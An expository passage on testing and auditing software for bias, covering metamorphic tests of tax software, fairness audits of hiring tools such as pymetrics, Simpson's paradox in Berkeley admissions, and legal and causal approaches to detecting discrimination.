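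Metamorphic relations can express more than equal treatment. One such relation is that a cancer diagnosis should not lengthen expected survival. Testing it could have automatically found the UK liver score's fault in handling cancer patients, but the tester would have needed enough medical knowledge to write the relation. A wrong relation produces false alarms. For example, a tester who believed that sin(*x*) equals sin(180° + *x*) would report faults in a correct calculator.

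Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, applied the method to OpenTaxSolver, a free program for US income tax. Working out the correct tax for one person takes accounting and legal expertise, so doing it for tens of thousands of invented taxpayers would be impractically expensive. Tax returns are private, so a large set of real ones isn't available either. But the law often makes clear how the taxes of two similar people should compare. With the help of legal and tax experts, Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues drew 16 such relations from the publications of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority.

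One relation concerns the earned income tax credit, which lowers the tax of workers on low and moderate incomes. In 2020, married people who filed separate tax returns could not receive it. Let *F* be the refund that the software calculates, with a negative number for tax owed. If *x* and *y* are two people who file separately and whose returns differ only in that *x* claims the credit, then

*F*(*x*) = *F*(*y*)

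because the claim should have no effect. The tool generated such pairs at random, concentrating on those that came furthest from satisfying the relation. When a return passed, it tried further variations of it until 90 in a row had passed. If only 95% of the variations were correct, a run of 90 passes would have a probability of 0.95<sup>90</sup>, or about 1%. Even so, passing is evidence that the software satisfies the relation, not proof.

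The tests found no failures in the 2018 and 2019 versions, but the 2020 version violated seven of the 16 relations and the 2021 version violated six. In 2020, the software let people who filed separately claim the credit in 16,381 of 19,936 tests. It also gave the credit to couples whose joint income was above the limit, in all 18,258 tests for 2020 and all 16,556 for 2021. Some rarer failures came from rounding when the refund was close to zero. US courts hold taxpayers responsible for mistakes made with tax software, so an undeserved refund can lead to a penalty.

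The relation for people filing separately had no failures in 2021 because the law had changed to let them claim the credit. Nobody had fixed the code, but the behavior that was an error in 2020 was now correct.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues also describe a test by Escher and Banovic, who used the official handbook to write their own version of a Pennsylvania website that tells people whether they may qualify for benefits. They ran both programs on invented households based on census data and found major errors in the state's version. Writing a second program takes more work than writing a few relations, but it can reveal a mistake that affects everyone equally, which a comparison between similar people may miss. In *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, Gogani-Khiabani, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) later had language models write tax software from legal documents and checked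 it with metamorphic tests.

### The fairness of the tax law

The tax tests treat the law as correct. If a programmer had thought it unjust to deny the credit to people filing separately, and had written the 2020 software to pay them, the software would have failed the test. Some of those people may have left a spouse and been unable to agree on a joint return. The test could not show whether they deserved the credit, and in 2021 lawmakers decided that they did.

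Under another of the 16 relations, a taxpayer aged 65 or over should do at least as well as an otherwise identical younger one, because the law gives older people a larger standard deduction. Themis would report age discrimination if it tested the same software for it. The larger refund is therefore correct under tax law but suspect under the norm that age should make no difference. A tester can't choose between these norms by examining the software.

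Some disadvantages do not appear in such comparisons. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues cite research finding that Black and white taxpayers with similar incomes are taxed differently because their circumstances differ in other ways. A tax program that ignores race will still pass any test that changes only race. To find the difference, a researcher would have to compare the tax paid by real Black and white households, and then argue about which of their circumstances should affect it. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues leave the fairness of tax law to future work.

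### When the software works with language

Relations are less reliable for software that reads and writes ordinary language. Terragni's group collected 191 relations from earlier research, such as the rule that a paraphrase should not change the answer. They used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three language models that are now old. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The researchers checked 937 failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. In the others, for example, the paraphrase might have changed the meaning, or both answers might have been acceptable.

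The tests also missed many errors. According to the underlying study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), the relation held in about 27% of test groups although the model's original answer was wrong. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed. The relations therefore flagged only about 10 of every 37 groups with a wrong original answer. Such a relation checks only whether the model's answers are consistent, so it misses cases where the model makes the same mistake about a sentence and its paraphrase.

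This limits fairness tests in the same way. A language model reading CVs for the apprenticeship program could mark down every applicant who mentioned a career break, men and women equally. Changing the name on a CV from Ana to Adam would not reveal this penalty.

### Measuring a gap with fewer queries

An outside auditor of a commercial language model usually sees only its answers and pays for each query. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, a method for estimating a fairness metric with fewer queries. The metric compares how well a model ranks cases from two groups. If a model ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one 90% of the time when the comments mention men and 80% of the time when they mention women, the gap is 0.10.

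BAFA begins with a small sample of the model's answers and trains two small stand-in models to fit them, one with the largest gap between the groups that the answers allow and the other with the smallest. These two gaps give a range of plausible values for the model's own gap. BAFA then queries the model on the texts where the stand-ins disagree most, since those answers should narrow the range fastest, and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

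Hartmann and colleagues compared this with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random from each group. The table gives the average number of queries each method needed.

| Audited model | Margin of error | BAFA | Stratified sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment classifier with deliberately added bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 | 41 times fewer |
| Comment classifier with deliberately added bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 | 6 times fewer |
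| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 | 5 times fewer |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 | 1.4 times fewer |

The fivefold saving is probably the better guide to real audits, because the researchers had given the classifier in the first two rows an unusually large gap. GPT-4.1-mini's gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an estimate with a margin of 0.05 could not reliably show that a gap existed. BAFA also uses a lot of computing time to train its stand-ins, which offsets some of the saving.

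The method needs fewer queries, but it doesn't reduce the work of preparing the data. In each test, the auditor started with about 50,000 texts and needed to know which group each concerned and what the right answer was. For toxic comments, the right answer is a matter of judgement. If the people who labelled the comments mistook a dialect for abuse, a model that repeats their mistake will look accurate.

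Auditors may also lack suitable texts or records. Hospitals hold patient files and employers hold job applications, but privacy rules make these hard to share. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, propose a system called AUDITOPUS, in which several auditors query the same model with their own records and share only counts. Each reports how many people from groups A and B it asked about and how many in each group received a positive decision. The metric is demographic parity, calculated from the totals:

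gap = (positive decisions in A / people in A) − (positive decisions in B / people in B)

Adding up the auditors' counts gives a better estimate than averaging their results. Suppose the model selects 5 of 10 men and 40 of 100 women from one employer's records, a gap of 10 percentage points in favour of men. It selects 30 of 100 men and 4 of 10 women from another employer's records, a gap of 10 points in favour of women. The average gap is zero, but in total the model selects 35 of 110 men (32%) and 44 of 110 women (40%).

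A participant could share false counts to make the model look fair. AUDITOPUS gives less weight to participants whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. In one set of experiments with some dishonest participants, this reduced the average error in the estimated gap from 0.158 to 0.034. Unfair models passed as fair in 3% of audits, compared with 97% without this weighting.

Biswas and colleagues count a model as unfair if the gap exceeds 0.05 in either direction. Their example of a "very unfair" model reads biographies of people in health care and labels 30% of the women and 2.8% of the men as nurses. But most nurses are women, so a model that identified every nurse correctly would probably count as unfair too. Such a gap could do harm if an employer used the model to choose whom to invite for nursing jobs, but might do none if a library used it to sort biographies by occupation.

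### What the user still has to supply

People must choose the groups, metric, inputs and tolerance for both methods, and BAFA also needs correct answers. These choices can determine whether the audit finds anything. For example, a comparison of men and women could miss a penalty that falls on mothers if women without children do better than average. To find it, an auditor has to think of comparing mothers with everyone else and know which applicants are mothers.

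One IBM toolkit alone offers more than 70 bias metrics. Chen and colleagues describe the choice among them as a question of requirements for the system's stakeholders to negotiate. In practice, auditors must also choose what to count as one decision. Once the stakeholders have agreed on a metric, the calculation is usually straightforward.

Setting the tolerance is also difficult. Requiring a gap of exactly zero is too strict, because chance alone produces small differences. Some researchers report a fault only when a gap is statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce one so large. But in a large enough sample, even a gap of a tenth of a percentage point can be significant, and someone still has to decide whether it matters.

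In practice, developers may make these choices informally. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people who worked on AI projects, all at one large South American software company. The interviewees' fairness testing was mostly ad hoc, and they lacked time, suitable tools and clear metrics. The paper also lists the steps that researchers recommend for fairness testing. The first is for engineers to specify what fairness they expect. An engineer who doesn't know why applicants have career gaps may leave out the most important expectation.

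The table sorts faults by what these tests need in order to find them.

| Fault | Can automated tests find it? | What they need, or why they miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashes on a valid application | Unaided | Only a list of permitted inputs |
| The program rejects Ben because of a mistyped cutoff | Once a norm is supplied | The written rule |
| Men receive an extra point | Once a norm is supplied | The norm that sex should make no difference |
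| The penalty for career gaps falls mainly on women | Once a norm is supplied | Realistic applicants whose sex is known, a metric and a tolerance |
| A cancer diagnosis raises predicted survival | Once a norm is supplied | A relation from medicine |
| The software gives a tax credit to people whom the law excludes | Once a norm is supplied | A relation from that year's tax law |
| The tax law is unfair, and the software applies it correctly | No | The tests use the law as their standard |
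| A model predicts cost when it should predict need | No, if the test data record only cost | The test data contain the same proxy as the model |
| The program harms a group that nobody thought to compare | No | The user has to name the groups |

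## Why can a system pass a bias audit and still disadvantage a group?

Even after choosing the groups and the metric, an auditor has to choose which decisions to count together, and that can determine whether a system passes. The company pymetrics sells software that screens job applicants for large employers. Its researchers had combined the software's recommendations for many jobs and found no adverse impact. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed the company's data one job at a time and found adverse impact against Black applicants in more than a tenth of the jobs they could test.

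### Screening by games

People who apply to a pymetrics client play 12 or 16 short online games, which are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from randomly chosen people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. Employers are unlikely to consider the others, because the average position attracts 2,404 applications.

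The hiring model does not use race, names or CVs. But it scores applicants by how closely they resemble people who already do the job, which reflects a judgement about whom the employer needs. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said in *Q&A* (Smith, 2026) that the way people play the games may act as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons, and someone at the poverty line may be more cautious than someone who has never missed a meal. Bana also suspects that the employees used to train the models were not very diverse. The study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

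The data cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022.

### The four-fifths rule

US federal agencies set out the usual test for adverse impact in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group to get the impact ratio:

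impact ratio = *s*<sub>1</sub> / *s*<sub>2</sub>

The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as evidence of adverse impact. This threshold is a rule of thumb, and under the guidelines smaller differences can also count as adverse impact in some circumstances.

Small numbers of applicants can produce a low ratio by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues also required the difference to be statistically significant. If *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of applicants in the two groups and *p* is the selection rate of both groups together, the test statistic is

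*z* = (*s*<sub>2</sub> − *s*<sub>1</sub>) / √(*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>))

and the difference counts if *z* is at least 1.96. Suppose a model recommends 18 of 40 Black applicants (45%) and 120 of 200 White applicants (60%). The ratio is 0.75, but *z* is only about 1.75, so the position is not flagged. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, *z* is about 5.5, and it is.

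Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, the group with the highest rate. The ratio is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule because it is above 0.8. But with so many applications, chance can't explain the gap (*z* is about 40).

### One job at a time

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, illustrates how a total can hide a disparity with software that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

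| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 700 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.71 |
| Finance | 300 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

The totals are equal, but that is no help to a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

When Bommasani and colleagues applied the rule to each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions, or 82 of the 772 with enough data on race. These positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of that group's applications. Nearly 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions showed adverse impact, and 14.74% of their applications went to those positions.

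In these positions, another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications would have succeeded if the models had recommended Black applicants as often as the most selected group, an average gap of 29 percentage points. But a gap of that size in a quarter of applications lowers the overall rate by only about 7.5 points, which isn't enough to bring the ratio below 0.8. So a large disparity in some positions may not show up in the total, even if no other position favours Black applicants. Exact reversals like the one in the invented example were probably rare, since only four of 877 positions showed adverse impact against White applicants.

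Grouping similar jobs hid much of the problem too. The table gives some of the study's results for Black applicants.

| Occupation group | Average impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.873 | 34 | 14.7% |
| Business and financial operations | 0.834 | 115 | 13.9% |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.809 | 48 | 16.7% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.646 | 8 | 25.0% |
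| Sales | 0.937 | 64 | 3.1% |

Only architecture and engineering would have failed on its average, and that group had just eight positions.

Testing hundreds of positions creates a risk of false alarms. If the models treated two groups exactly alike, *z* would exceed 1.96 by chance in about one comparison in 40, or 19 of 772. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged, or roughly four of the 82. It ranks the results from least to most likely to arise by chance, and the *k*th of *m* results has to meet a threshold of 0.05 × *k*/*m*. Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues think this higher figure may be just as relevant to enforcement, because an agency can choose which employers to investigate.

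Missing data are a bigger problem, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers expect that they undercounted the applicants affected, because they had to leave out positions with too few reports and could not count affected applicants who gave no race. That is reasonable, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race play the games differently from those who don't.

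### Where the unit came from

The company's arithmetic was sound. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that the researchers argued the company had asked the wrong question. The guidelines were written to identify discrimination by a single employer, and they apply to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues compare pooling results across jobs to checking a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, where the total numbers of men and women recommended could still be equal.

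The data do not show that applications should be grouped by position. A program could just as easily have grouped them by month, city or employer. The researchers chose position because they knew how US employment law works and how employers fill jobs. But that law may not apply to much of their data. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave none, and the most common city was London. The study therefore shows how the software performs by a US standard, not how many US employers might face a claim.

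Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment. The company had given the researchers its data and kept no power to veto their findings, which is unusual in this industry. External researchers funded by pymetrics had earlier found that the seven models they inspected were constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. This finding is compatible with the later results, because a model can meet the constraint on the people in its training data and fail it on the people who apply.

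### What a low ratio proves

Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict how well people do the job. This matters because, in the United States, an employer faced with a low impact ratio can argue that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The person suing can then answer that a less discriminatory test would have served equally well. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the standard for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces this law.

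If careful play in the balloon game made someone a better financial analyst, the employer would have a defence, though people might still disagree about whether it was good enough. If the game only picked out people who play like the current analysts, the employer would have excluded applicants for no good reason. The selection rates would be the same in both cases. To find out whether the game identifies better analysts, Bana suggests that employers let a random sample of applicants through the first stage and see how they do.

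The rule is now in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. OPM, the government's personnel office, removed references to them from its regulations, saying the guidelines encourage employers to consider race. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC also planned to rescind parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026.

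The objection has some force, since an employer who fears a ratio of 0.79 may be tempted to adjust results by race. Critics of the opinion, including former leaders of the agencies concerned, reply that the Supreme Court has for many years treated the bans on intentional discrimination and unjustified adverse impact as compatible, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. They also object to the department's view that selection procedures are presumptively job-related. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would remain liable for unjustified adverse impact even without the guidelines. The outcome of this dispute will not change the ratio that software calculates.

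### Passing New York City's audit

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must have audited the tool for bias no more than a year before its use, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio between these rates, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

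pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* contains such an audit, which the firm BABL AI completed in July 2025. It covers applicants from 2024, so it can't be compared directly with the study's data. Black applicants were now the most selected group, at 59.0%, followed by White applicants at 57.1%, Hispanic applicants at 54.2% and Asian applicants at 53.9%. The lowest impact ratio among these groups was 0.914, and the platform passed.

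The software may have improved since 2022. But the published audit gives one set of totals for all the models, so a reader can't tell whether Black applicants do well in every job or very well in some and badly in others. The city seems to expect combined totals. Bommasani and colleagues quote official guidance in which a vendor gives an auditor data from several employers, and the worked example appears to merge the data. The audit also lacked race data for 317,513 applicants, about two-thirds of the total.

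Harver did the testing itself, and BABL AI checked whether Harver's methods, documents and governance met a list of criteria. One criterion requires a justification for any ratio below 0.8, so a low ratio would not necessarily have meant failing the audit. BABL AI states that it did not certify the model as "bias-free", but pymetrics's summary for applicants describes its tools as "fair and unbiased".

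The audit covered only sex and race or ethnicity, so it could miss a penalty that falls on mothers. It lists age, disability, marital status and pregnancy among the characteristics it left out.

An audit's result also depends on the cutoff. BABL AI's report gives results for the default threshold, the 50th percentile, but employers can change the scoring bands. Suppose a program recommends 99% of men and 80% of women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.81, which passes, although women are 20 times as likely to be rejected. If an employer with fewer vacancies raises the cutoff, and the program recommends 30% of men and 15% of women, the ratio falls to 0.5.

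Few employers seem to have published audits since New York City began enforcing its bias audit law in July 2023. For a 2024 paper, Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers have discretion to decide that their tools fall outside it. They called this uncertainty "null compliance". In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

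### Rejected everywhere

Some people may be disadvantaged without belonging to any group that an audit compares. pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them when the person applies for another job through its platform. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model. Someone whose style of play the models score poorly can therefore fail repeatedly because of a single session.

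Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have received none. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% received none, but that is only about 20 people.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 models and found that at least 52 models would have recommended each applicant. But people do not apply for hundreds of jobs, so some could still be rejected everywhere they apply. A comparison by race or sex would not detect this problem if the people rejected were a mixed group. It is also unclear whether they would have a legal complaint, because style of play is not a protected characteristic.

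### When the total misleads in the other direction

Looking at each decision separately can also make an apparent disparity disappear. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined the figures in a 1975 paper in *Science*. These are the results for the six largest departments, which are usually known by letters:

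| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

The overall impact ratio for women is 0.68, which fails the four-fifths rule. Yet women did better than men in four of the six departments and only slightly worse in the other two. Only department A fails the rule, and there men were selected at a lower rate than women.

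The totals differ because men and women applied to different departments. Just over half of the men and 7% of the women applied to department A or B, which admitted most of their applicants. Most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The smaller unit is not always the right one, although it also gave the better answer for pymetrics. Comparing people within departments, which statisticians call conditioning on department, shows whether each department treated its own male and female applicants alike, but not whether the university gave women a fair chance of graduate study. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell thought that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded fields with less funding and poorer job prospects.

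Suppose a university cuts places in the subjects that women mostly choose and adds places in those that men mostly choose. Every department could still admit men and women at equal rates, but women as a whole would lose places. Comparing admission rates within each department makes sense as a check for prejudiced admissions tutors, but it can't show bias in how the university divides its money between departments.

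Among the applicants with eight years' experience in the earlier example, the apprenticeship program selects 95% of the men and 60% of the women, a ratio of 0.63, because more of the women have long career gaps. If an auditor compares only people with the same kind of work history, the disparity disappears, because everyone without a long gap gets an interview and nobody with one does. But an auditor who makes this comparison has already accepted the employer's view that gaps should count, which is the point in dispute.

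Auditors should control for a feature only if it is a legitimate reason for different results in the case at hand. A computer can calculate the disparity for every possible grouping, and often some groupings will make a system look fair while others make it look biased. To choose among them, someone has to know who makes each decision, how people come to be in each group, and what the complaint is about.

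### Can European discrimination law be automated?

EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. To apply this, a court has to decide which people to compare, how serious the harm is, how large a disparity matters and what evidence to accept. "Why fairness cannot be automated", a 2021 paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, reviews the case law and finds that judges settle these questions case by case, often without fixed thresholds. The paper argues that the law is flexible by design, so developers can't turn it into a test that software runs by itself.

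The outcome of one British case depended on how long a gap had lasted and whether it was justified, neither of which a fixed threshold measures. Employees once needed two years of service before they could claim unfair dismissal, and in 1985 about 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. The ratio is 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule. In 1999 the European Court of Justice said that these figures did not appear to show a considerable enough difference, but that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time. It left the decision to the British courts. In 2000 most of the judges in the House of Lords held that the persistent gap was enough to require a justification, and then accepted the one the government gave.

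Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell also worry that judges who rely on intuition will miss discrimination by software, which can disadvantage people in ways that nobody would think to look for. They therefore propose that developers routinely supply courts with a standard statistic, called conditional demographic disparity. For women applying to a university, one first calculates the demographic disparity (DD):

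DD = women's share of rejected applicants − women's share of admitted applicants

A positive number means that women are over-represented among the people rejected. For Berkeley's six departments together, women made up 46.1% of those rejected and 31.7% of those admitted, so the disparity is 14.4 percentage points. One then repeats the calculation within each department. In A it is −9.1 points, which favours women, and in E it is 4.5 points. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a tool for checking models, combines the results in an average weighted by the number of applicants:

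CDD = (1/*n*) × Σ *n*<sub>*i*</sub> × DD<sub>*i*</sub>

where *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of applicants in department *i* and *n* is the total. For Berkeley, the average is −1.9 points, slightly in favour of women.

Like the pooled ratio, this average can hide disparities that cancel out. In the invented warehouse and finance jobs, the disparity for Black applicants is −20.8 points in one and 20.8 in the other, so the average is zero. Anyone using the statistic to look for discrimination should also read the separate results. The statistic also can't show which features to condition on. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accept this limit because they want to standardise the evidence but leave its interpretation to judges.

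Hilde Weerts, Raphaële Xenidis and colleagues largely agreed in a 2023 paper subtitled "Or Why the Law is not a Decision Tree". They pointed out that every fairness metric contains normative assumptions, which developers often leave implicit. That includes conditional demographic disparity, which treats equal rates within the chosen groups as the natural starting point.

In "Directly Discriminatory Algorithms" (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth object to the general focus on indirect discrimination. They argue that some biased software discriminates directly, which employers can rarely justify under European law. On their view, a court may not need to weigh a statistical disparity if the program uses a criterion inseparable from a protected characteristic.

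The House of Lords decided a case of this kind in 1990. A council let people of state pension age swim free, and a man of 61 had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The rule did not mention sex, but the pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so the judges held that the council had discriminated directly. A program that checked the council's rule for the words "man" and "woman" would not have detected the problem unless it also had the pension ages.

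## Can domain knowledge be written into a detection tool?

A programmer could add the pension ages to such a checker, and it would then catch the council's swimming rule. But somebody would first have to realise that pension ages mattered. Researchers have tried to record this kind of knowledge for tools as causal diagrams, human verdicts on suspicious parts of a program, norms with exceptions, and rules for inspecting code and screens.

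### Marking what may carry an influence

A causal diagram consists of arrows that run from causes to the things they influence. A small one for the apprenticeship program might look like this:

sex → career gap → interview decision ← years of work

The first arrow is there because most people who stay at home with young children are women. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) ask the people who build or examine a system to mark the variables that may legitimately carry the influence of a protected characteristic, which they call resolving variables. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads from the protected characteristic to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

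Suppose the employer marks career gaps as resolving because it thinks recent practice matters in this trade. Sex affects the decision only through the gap, so the program shows no unresolved discrimination. A critic points out that apprentices learn the trade from scratch and leaves the gap unmarked, so the same program now shows unresolved discrimination. The employer and the critic may still agree about every arrow in the diagram and every number in the applicants' records.

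The same thing can happen with Kilbertus and colleagues' own example, the Berkeley admissions. They treat the choice of department as resolving, so only a direct influence of sex on admission would count against the university. Someone who blames the university for how it divides places among departments could refuse to treat that choice as resolving, and would get the opposite verdict.

The method also needs a rule for variables that nobody has marked. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two viewpoints. The sceptical one treats every route as suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it. The benevolent one treats every route as acceptable unless it passes through a variable marked as a proxy. Suppose the diagram also showed that sex affects how far applicants can travel, and the program used that distance. If nobody had marked distance, the sceptical test would flag it and the benevolent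 test would accept it.

Better statistics can't replace the diagram. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no measure calculated only from people's characteristics, their outcomes and the program's predictions is always enough to determine whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. They showed that two diagrams from an earlier paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro can produce identical statistics even though, with the same variable marked as resolving, the predictor shows unresolved discrimination in only one of them.

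Once someone has marked a proxy, a calculation can remove its influence, which may take more than deleting it from the inputs. Suppose the program also uses a skills test, and a long gap lowers people's results by 4 points because they are out of practice. Let *G* be 1 for applicants with a long gap and 0 for everyone else, and let *S* stand for everything else that affects the test result. If the program's score is a weighted sum of the test result and *G*, then

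test = *S* − 4*G*

score = *a* × test + *b* × *G* = *a* × *S* + (*b* − 4*a*) × *G*

If *b* = 4*a*, the gap has no overall effect, because people with gaps get the four points back. A program that isn't given the gap as an input can't make this correction, so Ana would still lose the points. An employer could object that being out of practice is a real disadvantage at work, which would again be an argument about how to mark the diagram.

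Someone also has to know that the gap itself lowers a test result by four points. Comparing the average results of people with and without gaps would not show this if sex also affected test results in some other way. The 2017 paper contains no experiments, and its method assumes that somebody can draw a valid diagram. Kilbertus's later restatement, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), makes "deliberate judgment calls" by modellers and stakeholders central to the proposal.

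### Asking a person about each suspicious part

A diagram helps only if somebody thinks of career gaps before the analysis begins. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, reversed the order. Their algorithm searches a program's code for parts that act as proxies, and only then asks a person whether each use is acceptable. They call this person or team a "normative judgment oracle". It judges ways of using information, whereas a test oracle judges outputs. The procedure is as follows:

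1. The auditor supplies the program's code, records of people that include the protected characteristic, and two thresholds.
2. The algorithm takes each part of the program that calculates something, such as the check for a gap of more than twelve months.
3. It measures how strongly the result of that part is associated with the protected characteristic.
4. It measures how much the part influences the final decision.
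5. If both numbers reach their thresholds, it passes the part to the oracle.
6. If the oracle rejects the use, a second algorithm replaces something in or near that part with a constant, choosing the change that costs the least accuracy. The search then starts again.

For a part with result *X* and a protected characteristic *Z*, the association is

*d*(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − (*H*(*X*|*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*)) / *H*(*X*, *Z*)

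*H*(*X*|*Z*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains after *Z* is known, and *H*(*X*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about both together. The association is 0 if *X* and *Z* are independent, and 1 if each determines the other. The influence is the probability that the decision would change if the part's result for one random person were replaced with its result for another.

In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women with eight years of work, 5 of the men and 40 of the women have long gaps. The association between gaps and sex is about 0.09. Since 22.5% of applicants have a gap and the gap decides every case, the influence is 2 × 0.225 × 0.775, or about 0.35. An association threshold of 0.05 would send the gap penalty to the oracle, but a threshold of 0.1 would not, despite the large difference in selection rates.

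Searching a program's code can reveal bias that comparing outcomes misses. In one of the paper's examples, a bank offers loans in mostly white areas and hides this by also making offers elsewhere to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. Offers may then look unrelated to race, but the code still contains a postcode check that predicts race.

To demonstrate the method, Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that sorts records using a series of yes-or-no questions, on about 48,000 records to predict who has a high income, as a bank might when considering loans. They left out sex. The search found that the first question in the tree was about relationship status, whose possible values include "husband" and "wife". The repair algorithm left this proxy in place but brought its influence below the threshold by replacing a later question about education.

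The same team's companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), applies the method to several kinds of private information. When the researchers deleted relationship status and retrained a similar model, the retrained model contained a new proxy for marital status, made from age, sex and investment losses. The table shows how the researchers judged some proxies from both papers.

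| What the program predicts or decides | Proxy | Protected information | The researchers' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a high income, for loan decisions | Being a husband or wife | Sex | Probably inappropriate |
| Whose school grades will suffer | Little time spent studying | Alcohol use | Appropriate |
| Who sees advertisements for credit cards | Low income | Health | Justifiable |
| Who sees advertisements for credit cards | Number of children | Health | Possibly inappropriate |
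| Who sees advertisements for contraceptives | Little education | Religion | Potentially concerning |

These verdicts rest on knowledge that the algorithm doesn't have, such as how studying relates to grades. The researchers gave them only as illustrations. They suggest that a company's compliance team, with experts in law, ethics and technology, could act as the oracle, but they did not test whether its answers would be good or consistent. They also say that choosing the thresholds is a normative judgement.

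The search works well within its limits. The researchers proved that the algorithm would find every part of a program that fitted their definition of a proxy, and in a test it found every proxy for alcohol use that they had planted in models that predicted grades. But the definition omits cases in which many weak proxies add up to a strong one. The method also needs the program's code, and the researchers considered it impractical for large neural networks. And if the records don't show the link between gaps and sex, the algorithm flags nothing for the oracle to judge.

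### Norms with exceptions

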